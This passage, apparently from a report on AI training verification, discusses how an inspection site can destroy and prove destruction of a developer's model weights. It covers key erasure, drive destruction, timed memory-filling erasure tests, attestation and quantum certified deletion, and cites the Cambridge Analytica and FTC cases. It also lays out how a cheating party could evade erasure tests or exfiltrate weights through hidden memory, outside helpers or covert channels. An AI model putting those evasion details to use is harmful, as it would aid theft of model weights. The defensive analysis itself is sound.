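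Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend erasing data by destroying its encryption key only if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it. If a drive ever held a readable version, fragments may survive in its spare blocks. Someone must also know where every copy of the key is and be able to destroy each one. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting this method for devices with backed-up or escrowed keys, unless the owner is very sure how those copies were managed.

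That last warning would apply to an escrow arrangement for replay. If five organisations each hold a share of a key and any three shares can rebuild it, three organisations must destroy their shares before the key is unrecoverable. Even then, a thief who had copied shares earlier could make it possible to rebuild the key. Encrypting inspection copies with separate keys that are never escrowed avoids the problem. In the specimen transfer, the developer made a new key for the journey and no escrow agent ever held it.

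Many drives encrypt everything automatically and can erase their own internal key. The parties would have to trust the manufacturer's claim that this works. Wei and colleagues found that one drive "erased" itself this way in less than a second, but they could not check whether the key was gone. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that they could access the data on several self-encrypting drives from Crucial and Samsung without knowing the password. The developer should therefore encrypt the files before they reach the drive and treat the drive's own encryption only as extra protection.

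A future weakness in the encryption could also make a destroyed file readable again. The 256-bit keys are probably safe, even against the quantum computers that many governments expect, but the public-key methods that protect a key in transit may not be. In the joint facility's procedure, the developer encrypts each file key with a public key from the site's machine, and a courier carries the encrypted keys. Somebody who copied both the drives and the encrypted keys could use a future quantum computer to recover the file keys, even after the site had destroyed its private key. NIST published replacement methods designed to resist such attacks in 2024, and a replay site should use one from the start, because changing the method later wouldn't protect keys already copied.

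Some schemes combine key destruction with ordinary erasure. Wei and colleagues describe a design called SAFE, in which a drive destroys its key and then erases every block. Inspectors can take the drive apart and check that the blocks are empty, but they can't check that a key is gone this way. Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) worked on reducing the overhead of combining the two methods when a drive has to delete data continually. In their tests, the combination had 71% less overhead than erasing blocks and 37% less than relying on encryption. A replay site has an easier task, because it can erase whole drives and doesn't need to limit wear.

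### Physical destruction

The most convincing way to dispose of a delivery drive is to destroy it in front of both sides, so that each can check its serial number against the custody log and watch it go into the destruction machine.

Drilling a hole through a solid-state drive can leave most of its flash chips intact, because the chips are small. Shredding may not be enough either, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data. Recent flash chips store more than 10 gigabits per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 mm wide could hold around 5 GB. Reading it would be extremely difficult, but a government might think it worthwhile for the weights of a leading model. Melting or burning the pieces afterwards removes this risk.

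Destroying the drives would cost little compared with the price of the chips. At 3 TB per drive, the 0.48 PB for 30 segments would need 160 drives. Even at €1,000 each, destroying them all would cost €160,000, compared with about $30 million for a cluster of 1,000 AI chips. The parties can afford to destroy every drive but will want to keep the chips, so they should arrange the replay to leave nothing in the servers that needs destroying.

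### A replay that leaves little behind

The simplest protection against remnants on a drive is to have no drives in the replay servers. The replay could work like this:

1. Technicians remove every drive from the servers before either side seals them.
2. The servers start over the room's internal network from a small operating system that both sides have examined.
3. The delivery drives connect to a separate storage server, which handles only encrypted data.
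4. The replay servers decrypt the files directly into memory.
5. When the replay ends, the servers overwrite their memory and the operators switch off the power.
6. The two sides destroy the delivery drives in the room.

Amodo Design has built a small version of the second step. Its engineers stripped down an operating system for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, leaving out even the display drivers, and loaded it over a network. They haven't yet worked out how to fit the drivers for AI chips into such a small system. They also ask what a data centre would look like with its storage outside the server racks. Removing the drives would speed up timed erasure tests too, since writing to disks is the slowest part.

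Ordinary operating systems can write the contents of memory to disk, often without users noticing. When memory is full, the system may move part of it to a drive (paging), and when a program crashes, the system may save the program's memory to a file for debugging. Either could store readable weights. Removing the drives prevents these writes locally, but the storage server on the same network still has a disk, so the technicians should also turn both features off.

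The replay also needs a way to recover from hardware faults. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 100-hour replay on 1,000 chips would have about two interruptions, and restarting from the beginning each time could add days. The servers could keep a spare copy of the training state in each other's memory instead of on a disk. With eight chips and 1 TB of ordinary memory per server, a 12 TB copy would take up about a tenth of the 125 servers' total memory. A power cut would erase this copy, so the servers could also save an encrypted copy to the storage server under a temporary key. The key would have to be kept somewhere a power cut couldn't erase it, perhaps on paper, with each side's officer holding half.

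Encrypting each segment with its own key limits the damage from mistakes and also suits an escrow release. If one key opened all 30 drawn segments, a thief who found it on day 100 of the 125 days of replays could read every drive still in the room. With separate keys, the thief would get only one segment, and the site could destroy each key about four days after it arrived.

No removable media should leave the room intact, including phones, spare drives, paper printouts and failed components. Failed parts need particular attention because technicians usually return a broken drive or memory module to its maker for a refund, and a module that no longer accepts commands can't be overwritten. At a replay site, the parties would have to assume such a module still holds secrets and destroy it.

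### When to destroy the evidence

The developer wants every copy destroyed as soon as the replay ends, but the inspector may need them if somebody challenges the result. Suppose the replay of segment 1,417 fails and the developer blames a faulty chip in the cluster. If the site has already wiped everything, the inspector has only a number showing that the error was too large, and other countries would have to choose between the inspector's word and the developer's.

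Keeping everything until the end of the inspection would satisfy the inspector, but the first checkpoint would stay at the site for four months, along with up to 29 others. Courts accept similar delays when companies exchange secrets in a lawsuit. The Northern California model order gives the receiving side 60 days after the case is finally over to return or destroy the material. But the secrets in those cases are rarely worth as much as a leading AI model.

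The two sides can avoid most of the conflict over destroying the copies because the developer has the originals. After each replay, the inspector keeps the commitments, the custody log and the verdict, with the error rounded so that its last digits can't carry a hidden message. The site destroys everything else. If a dispute arises, the developer sends the same files again, the machine checks them against the Merkle root, and a different cluster repeats the replay.

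The compromise works only if the developer keeps its archive, so it needs the rule that a missing file counts as a failed challenge. Leaving the encrypted drives at the site wouldn't remove the need for that rule, because the developer could still refuse to release the key.

The end state of the first replay is the one item that can't be requested again, because small hardware differences mean that a second replay won't reproduce it exactly. If the first replay fails and the second passes, engineers would want to compare the two end states. A difference in a few layers would suggest a faulty chip, while differences throughout the model would suggest a wrong setting or a different software version. It is therefore reasonable to keep the first end state until the second replay has finished, provided that the site encrypts it and each side holds half of the key.

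The table suggests when to hold material back from destruction.

| What happened | What the site keeps | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The replay passed | No files | – |
| The replay failed | The recomputed end weights (4 TB), encrypted | A second replay has finished, or two weeks have passed |
| The clusters disagreed | Each cluster's end weights, encrypted | The same |
| The encrypted file arrived with the wrong hash | The delivery drives, without the key | The joint laboratory has examined them |
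| Somebody may have tampered with a machine | The machine, sealed | Both sides have examined it |

If tampering is suspected, wiping the machine could destroy the proof, because malicious software may exist only in memory. But leaving it on would keep the model in memory too. The operators could first hash the running programs and record the hashes, which contain no weights, then clear the memory that holds the model and seal the machine. This might still destroy evidence hidden among the weights, but the alternative is to let investigators work on a live copy of the developer's model.

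An inspector could abuse a hold by declaring disputes just to keep files at the site, and a developer could drag out a dispute to avoid a finding. Each hold should cover one segment and expire on a fixed date, and only the panel that handles objections should be able to extend it. The agreement could also limit the number of open holds. With a limit of two, for example, if a third segment failed, the site would finish the second replay of one disputed segment before starting any new segment.

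### What a signed certificate is worth

Companies that erase drives normally issue a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that it list the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how somebody checked the result, and the name and signature of the person responsible, with the date and place. These certificates help people find mistakes. If the custody log lists four drives and the certificates cover only three, somebody needs to look for the fourth.

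A signed certificate is much weaker evidence that no copies remain than that particular devices were sanitised. The draft acknowledges that if an organisation loses track of its devices, its records show only that it sanitised some of them. The certificate may also be wrong. In 2011, a drive falsely reported that it had been erased, and an operator who relied on that message would have signed a false certificate in good faith. The draft says that sampling a drive's contents after an erase command is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. That may be sensible for an office clearing out old computers, but it wouldn't satisfy a rival government.

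Facebook relied on signed certificates of destruction after losing control of user data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and their Facebook friends. He passed data from the project to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. After *The Guardian* reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook demanded its deletion. Kogan and a former Cambridge Analytica employee, Christopher Wylie, certified in 2016 that they had destroyed the data, and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive did so in April 2017.

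In March 2018, *The New York Times* reported that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. A former employee told the newspaper he had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes of it, unencrypted, on Cambridge Analytica's servers. The company said it had deleted the data. Wylie said he had only had to tick a box, sign the form and return it, and that Facebook had made no effort to check. The UK's data protection regulator, which seized the company's equipment, later concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted all the Facebook data promptly.

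Facebook then sent forensic auditors to the company's London office, more than two years after it first asked for the deletion. The regulator asked them to leave so that they wouldn't interfere with its own investigation. By then, an outsider checking for deletion could also damage the evidence, and nobody had agreed beforehand whether verifying deletion or preserving evidence took priority.

The case also raised the question of what else a deletion has to cover. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to destroy the data along with any work derived from it, including algorithms and equations. The company was already bankrupt. Other FTC cases dealt with similar problems:

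- In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them indefinitely. It had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models that it had developed with users' pictures.
- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent, as well as any models or algorithms built with it.
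- In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping written transcripts of what children had said to its Alexa assistant after their parents asked for deletion. Amazon paid $25 million to settle the case.

A company can delete a recording and still keep what mattered in it by keeping a transcript. In a replay, the equivalents of the transcript would be the recomputed end state, a smaller model trained to imitate the developer's, or notes on the contents of a data shard. A destruction certificate should therefore cover both the files and anything made from them.

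The Everalbum order required the company to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A false statement could lead to prosecution, and the FTC can ask a court for heavy fines when a company violates an order. A sworn statement is better than an unsworn one because the signer risks more, but the FTC still depends on employees, journalists or its own investigators to catch a lie. Between rival governments, only the harm from being exposed would deter a false statement. If the chance of discovering a hidden copy were 1%, that harm would have to be more than 100 times the copy's value to deter a government from keeping it.

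The certificate would be more useful if both sides signed it after watching the destruction together. How much it would prove depends on what they state in it.

| Statement | How the other side can check it |
|---|---|
| The drive with the serial number ending in 073 is destroyed | Its officer compares the number with the custody log and watches |
| The site's copy of key K-1417 is destroyed | It examines the program beforehand and sees the machine lose power |
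| The replay servers' memory is empty | A timed erasure test |
| Nobody kept another copy, or anything made from the files | No direct check exists |

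## Testing a claim that the copies were deleted

No test can confirm that every copy of a checkpoint is gone. A copy on a drive in another city has no effect on the machines at the replay site, so an examiner would find them in the same state whether or not that copy exists. Searching more machines doesn't solve the problem, because the copy could be on one that the examiner missed.

The two sides can test two narrower claims:

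- A particular machine now holds nothing except data that the checking party chose.
- Nothing secret left the replay room between the release of the decryption key and the wiping of the machines.

The developer needs evidence that no copy left the room during the replay and that the machines were wiped afterward. If an operator smuggles out the weights on the second day, the machines can still pass a perfect wiping test on the fifth. Even if the room stays closed, the weights can leave on the inspector's equipment if nobody tests it. If both claims hold, no readable copy from the replay survives outside people's memories. Neither claim covers theft of the same files from the developer's own archive.

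### Who tests whom

In a deletion test, the developer checks the inspector, whose machines have held the developer's files. This reverses the usual roles, so the inspector becomes what the research papers call the prover.

The experiments by Amodo Design described below were also meant for the opposite situation, in which an inspector makes a developer wipe its own data centre so that no hidden work carries over. The test works the same way in both cases.

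The inspector has its own reason to run the test before each replay. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, notes that wiping a device protects the previous owner's secrets and assures the next owner that no malicious program remains. The inspector would want that assurance if its cluster had been in the developer's building for months.

### Filling the memory

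In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices such as sensors, to clear out malicious software before an update. The checker sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device has to return a checksum of all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds it has no room for anything else, apart from the small program that runs the test.

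Later versions replace the checksum with spot checks:

1. The device fills its memory with data that the checker sent or specified.
2. The checker asks for the contents of one random location.
3. The device has to answer correctly before a deadline.
4. The checker repeats this many times.

If the device has used a fraction f of its memory to hide something, it is missing that fraction of the fill. Its chance of passing r challenges has the same form as a cheater's chance in the random draw of segments:

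probability of escape ≈ (1 − f)^r

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a device with 100 KB of memory and a 6 KB malicious program. After 112 challenges, the program has less than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping erasure.

The same formula applies to the replay cluster in the running example. Its 1,000 chips have about 80 TB of fast memory and its 125 servers have 125 TB of ordinary memory, about 205 TB in total. The table shows how many challenges the developer would need for a 99.9% chance of detecting each hidden item, at one challenge per millisecond.

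| Hidden item | Size | Challenges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in the form used to run the model | 2 TB | About 700 | Under a second |
| One data shard | 40 GB | About 35,000 | 35 seconds |
| Part of a data shard | 1 GB | About 1.4 million | 24 minutes |
| A decryption key | 32 bytes | About 44 trillion | 1,400 years |

Spot checks are therefore very good at finding a hidden model but useless for finding a hidden key. To guard against hidden keys, the developer has to rely on cutting the power and on keeping keys away from the inspector's machines.

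Machines with no hidden weights will occasionally answer late, but excusing faults makes cheating easier, as it does with lost files. If the developer excused three wrong or late answers out of 700, the chance of missing hidden weights would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. Doubling the number of challenges would bring that chance back below 0.1% and add less than a second.

### Helpers outside the machine

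A cheating device can send the random data to an accomplice, which stores it and supplies the answers. Perito and Tsudik's method counters this by jamming radio signals near the device during the test. Trujillo-Rasua notes that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some frequencies.

He also proves, for a standard model of security protocols, that no erasure test can work if the accomplice may be arbitrarily close to the checker. A secure test does exist if the accomplice must stay some minimum distance away, because signals take time to travel. Contactless payment systems use the same principle when they time a card's replies to detect someone relaying them from elsewhere.

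Bursuc and colleagues point out a flaw in Trujillo-Rasua's protocol. The checker moves step by step through a structure in the device's memory, so a cheating device can gradually delete the parts that later challenges can no longer reach and still answer correctly. Their own protocols choose every challenge independently, so any part of the memory can be checked at any time.

Timing is a weak protection in a data centre. Within a deadline of one millisecond, a signal in glass fibre can reach a computer 100 km away and return, and a server in the same room needs only the microsecond or two mentioned earlier. Cankaya therefore says the checker must either measure times precisely enough to notice such exchanges or physically disconnect the machine. Disconnection is easier at a replay site, since the room should have no open line to the outside anyway.

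Other machines inside the room can also hide part of the model. If the developer tests server A while part of the model sits on server B, the servers can swap contents before the test of server B, and both will pass. The developer therefore has to fill and challenge every device at once. If the room has 205 TB of memory and has to hold 205 TB of random data, no machine has space to store anything for another.

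### Making the answers slow to recompute

The checker can stream the fill to the machines or let them generate it from a short seed.

Streaming is simpler. Amodo Design calculates that sending 500 TB, the amount for a full rack including its disks, over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. The 205 TB in the replay cluster would take a little over an hour. The developer doesn't have to store all the data, because it can generate the stream from a secret key and later regenerate only the pieces it has challenged. The inspector's machines never receive the key, so they can't regenerate the stream.

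If the machines generate the fill themselves, the link no longer matters, but a cheat could delete the fill, keep the 32-byte seed and compute each answer when the challenge arrives. Computing an answer from the seed therefore has to take longer than the deadline allows.

A simple chain of hashes doesn't achieve this. Suppose each block of memory holds a 32-byte "label", the hash of the previous label. A cheat could store every tenth label and recompute any other with at most nine hashes, freeing 90% of the memory.

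Bursuc and colleagues arrange the labels in a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links, instead. Each label is the hash of its own number and the labels of its "parents", the points with links leading to it:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

The device can't compute a label until it has the parents' labels. The graph must also be "depth-robust", which means that long paths remain whichever points somebody removes. The device has to store m labels, and a cheat should need γ hashes to recompute a missing one. If somebody removes any s points, where s is less than m, at least m − s of the stored labels must still lie at the end of a path of γ points or more.

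Removing a point from the graph represents a cheater keeping that point's label, which the cheater then doesn't have to compute. A cheater who keeps s labels can therefore quickly answer at most s of the m possible challenges. For any other challenge, the cheater has to compute at least γ hashes in order. Extra processors don't speed up a single path, because each hash needs the previous result.

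To build such a graph, the designers join two copies of a smaller graph through a dense set of links, then join two copies of the result, and so on. The device can compute the labels in almost the same space as the final labels occupy, so it needs very little spare memory where data could be hidden. But it has to compute many intermediate labels that it later overwrites. To fill memory with 2^k labels, it needs about 2(k² + k + 3) hashes for each label it keeps.

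The proof covers nearly the whole memory only if the cheat computes valid labels and never guesses. For a cheat that may do anything, the formula of Bursuc and colleagues guarantees only that about 80% of the memory is full, for 130 GiB of memory and 32-byte labels. They consider this restriction on the cheat plausible and leave closing the gap to future work. The proof for a streamed fill is tighter, leaving out only about 6 GB of the cluster's 205 TB with 4 KB blocks. The replay cluster is small enough to fill over a single link, so the developer should probably choose streaming.

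### Amodo Design's measurements

The prototype by Bursuc and colleagues erased only 32 KB, in a simulation on a desktop computer. Amodo Design has tried the method on hardware closer to what a replay site would use. Its engineers first wiped more than 1,900 MB of a Raspberry Pi's 2 GB memory and all of an attached solid-state drive, then worked on a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

They assumed a deadline of one millisecond. The server's processor computed about 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheat could compute

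40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

before the answer was due. Recomputing a missing label must therefore take more hashes than that. The graph's design allows only powers of two, and the next one up is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Covering 130 GiB of memory with a single graph would take 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 for each label kept, and about 61 hours. A graph that size is far deeper than necessary, because one with 65,536 labels already has long enough paths and fills only 2 MiB. The engineers split the memory into 2 MiB pieces and built a separate graph for each, which reduces the work to about 550 hashes per label and would by itself cut the time to about 16 hours. Working on many pieces at the same time cuts it much further.

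The company estimates that this method would take 43 minutes to wipe all the memory that needs power to hold data in a GB200 compute tray, a recent type of Nvidia server. It scaled this figure up from tests on the H200. The wipe would take less than 1% as long as a 100-hour replay.

The AI chips use a different hash function from the main processor. Each function runs much faster on the type of chip that uses it, so someone cheating gains little by using the AI chips to recompute answers for the ordinary memory, or the other way round.

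The margin between 40,900 and 65,536 is small. A processor 60% faster at this hash could answer in time without storing the label, and a government that had tampered with a machine might have added a circuit to do this. Larger pieces would widen the margin. By the formula above, pieces of 131,072 labels would double the work for a cheat and add only about 12% to the wipe. Pieces of about a million labels would multiply the cheat's work by 16 and add about 54% to the wipe.

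Bursuc and colleagues also describe a lightweight version with only about 46 hashes per label, but it is less attractive because recomputing a missing label may take as few as 16 hashes. At Amodo's measured speed, that takes 0.4 microseconds. The answer would have to arrive sooner than that, but two servers cannot exchange a message so quickly.

The first version of Amodo's post miscalculated the wiping time because it left out part of the requirement that a device keep only labels that would be hard to recompute. The figures above come from the corrected version. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments yet, so the 43 minutes is best treated as an early estimate.

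Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and filling its 1 TB took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel might help. Replay servers without drives, described in the previous section, avoid the delay.

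### What a filled memory can still hide

Some memory has to stay unwiped, because the operating system and the program that fills the rest need space. Amodo expects to get this below 1 GiB with a stripped-down operating system like the one in the previous section. If each of the 125 servers kept 1 GiB, 134 GB would stay unwiped across the cluster. That is about 7% of the 2 TB weights, but enough to hold three copies of a 40 GB data shard. The operators should therefore switch off the power after the test, which clears this memory too.

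The test also depends on an accurate list of the hardware. A server with 4 TB of undeclared flash memory on its circuit board would pass the test even if it still held the whole model. Taking apart ten of 125 servers after the test has only an 8% chance of including a single altered one, so the developer should also look inside every machine when it arrives.

The test also can't reach the spare blocks in solid-state drives. Bursuc and colleagues warn that a proof of secure erasure isn't a data erasure tool, since it isn't designed to defeat laboratory recovery. The parties should destroy any drive that has held readable files, even if it passes the test.

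The developer, as the checker, could also abuse the test by claiming that honest machines had failed. The inspector might then lose servers worth about $240,000 each. To prevent this, each side could record every challenge, answer and time on its own machines. After the test, the developer would reveal its key for the random data so that the inspector could check which answers were right.

### Showing that nothing left the room

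The developer has to watch the room from the moment it releases the key until the last machine has passed the test or reached the shredder. Guards, searches and cameras cover people and objects, but data could also leave through cables or through unintended signals such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use.

To monitor cables, the developer can use the traffic hashing from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and its gateway device, which removes signals that hashing can't catch. This is easier for a replay room than for a whole data centre, because the only output allowed is a verdict of a few bytes and some log entries.

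Unintended signals are harder to rule out, but loud fans and flickering lights are too slow to leak all the weights. Sending out 2 TB of weights during a 100-hour replay would take about 44 megabits per second without a break. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second would leak about 45 MB in the same time, which is 0.002% of the weights but enough for about 11 million tokens of training data.

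The same channel could send a 32-byte key in a quarter of a second. A thief who had copied the encrypted drives on their way to the site could then decrypt the model. The developer could avoid this by decrypting the files on a small computer of its own inside the room and passing only the decrypted files to the inspector's cluster. The cluster can still check them against the Merkle root, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the developer's computer. Stealing the model would then require getting all 2 TB out of the room.

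If the guards lose sight of the room, the length of the gap matters. A drive that writes one gigabyte per second can store the weights in about 33 minutes. An insider who first reduced the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to shrink a model with a modest loss of quality, would need about eight minutes. After a gap of eight minutes or more, the developer should assume someone has a copy, even if every machine later passes its test.

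### Other ways to support a deletion claim

The table compares the timed test with three alternatives.

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Timed filling test | The declared memory held only the checker's data at the time of the test | The hardware list is complete, every device took the test at once, and no outside helper could answer |
| Witnessed destruction | Nobody can read this device again | It is the device that held the data, and the pieces are too small or too damaged to read |
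| Attested computation | An approved program handled the files on a protected machine | The chip's protections hold, even against its owner |
| Quantum certified deletion | The recipient can no longer decrypt a particular encrypted message | The recipient hasn't decrypted it yet, and both sides have quantum equipment |

Witnessed destruction is the strongest option for any single device because it also destroys hidden memory that the timed test would miss. It suits the cheap delivery drives better than the replay cluster, though an inspector might accept it for the cluster once, at the end of an agreement.

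#### Attested computation

The other methods examine a machine after the replay. Hardware attestation could also let the developer control which program handled its files during the replay. The developer would release the decryption key only to a chip that had proved it was running an approved program, and that program would erase its memory when it finished. If the chip's protections worked, no other program would have access to the decrypted files.

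Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, describe a recent system that could do part of this. It certifies facts about confidential files, such as a dataset's statistics or a model's test scores, without showing anyone the files:

1. The owner checks that a control program is running unaltered in a protected part of an Intel processor.
2. The owner uploads the files and a program to analyse them.
3. A protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 runs the program without network access. The program can read the inputs and write only to an output folder.
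4. The control program signs a certificate containing hashes of the program, the inputs and the outputs, along with the machine's location and an estimate of the energy it used.

Anyone can check the certificate later, even after the protected environment is gone. In one test, the system ran a benchmark on a small language model in about 65 minutes and produced a 25 KB certificate.

CACTEE doesn't certify deletion. It uses "ephemeral" for facts that exist only while a computation is running, such as its location, not for data that disappears afterwards. A replay site would have to add a wiping step to the approved program, and the certificate would then show that this program had run.

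The threat model is the more serious obstacle. Akkus and Rimac assume that the chip's protections are intact and that the file owner and the operator don't conspire, and they leave out physical attacks and attacks that read secrets from signals such as power use. Those assumptions fail where a rival government controls the machine, as with the confidential computing discussed for the joint facility. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a fault in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because they added no circuits, the fault was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Attestation is therefore useful as an extra layer inside a guarded room, or between companies that trust the same chipmaker, but rivals shouldn't rely on it alone.

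#### Quantum certified deletion

The argument at the start of this section applies to ordinary data. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and in 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design encryption with a deletion certificate. It works roughly as follows, with single particles of light (photons) as the carriers:

1. The sender encodes secret bits in some photons, using horizontal or vertical polarisation. It mixes in test photons with diagonal polarisation, and doesn't reveal which are which.
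2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and reports the results. This destroys the information in the horizontal and vertical photons.
3. The sender checks the results for the test photons. A recipient that had measured them the other way would get each one right only half the time, so it would have about a one in a million chance of passing 20 tests.
4. If the results are correct, the recipient can't read the message even if it later obtains the key.

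This proves deletion, but only of messages that the recipient hasn't read. A replay has to decrypt the weights and load them into ordinary chips, and from then on anyone who controls the machine can copy them.

This quantum method would fit escrow better, where an agent holds files that may never need to be opened. The developer could encrypt a checkpoint in the usual way and put only the 32-byte key into quantum form, which would take far fewer photons than encoding the whole file. The agent could later prove that it had deleted the key, but it would have to store the quantum states until then. Laboratories have preserved some quantum states for hours, while the escrow arrangement in the earlier example lasts more than seven months. For now, the parties would do better to split the key among several holders.

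### A checklist for judging a deletion claim

The developer can ask these questions before accepting that an inspection is over. If any answer about the room, the hardware list or the timing of the tests is bad, the developer should treat the model as copied. Other problems can usually be fixed by repeating the test or destroying a device.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What does the claim cover? | The delivered files, the recomputed end states, saved progress, keys, notes and anything made from them |
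| Does the custody log include every device that held readable files? | Yes, including failed parts and storage servers |
| Did anyone lose sight of the room? | No, or only for less time than it takes to copy the weights |
| What left the room? | Only the verdict and agreed log entries, which the developer checked bit by bit |
| Could anyone outside have the encrypted files? | Possibly, but the inspector's machines never held the keys |
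| Is the hardware list complete? | Both sides looked inside the machines on arrival and dismantled a random sample afterwards |
| Who chose the fill and the challenges? | The developer, which kept the challenges secret until the memory was full |
| Did all devices take the test at once? | Yes, with no connection to anything outside the test |
| How much could have stayed hidden? | A stated amount, with the chance of detecting it and the number of late answers excused |
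| Could a faster chip have recomputed the answers? | No, because the developer streamed the fill or left a margin of at least ten times |
| What happened to the memory that the test couldn't fill? | The operators cut the power, and both sides watched |
| What happened to the drives? | Both sides watched their destruction and checked the serial numbers |
| Who signed the result? | Both sides, in a statement limited to the devices and the period they checked |
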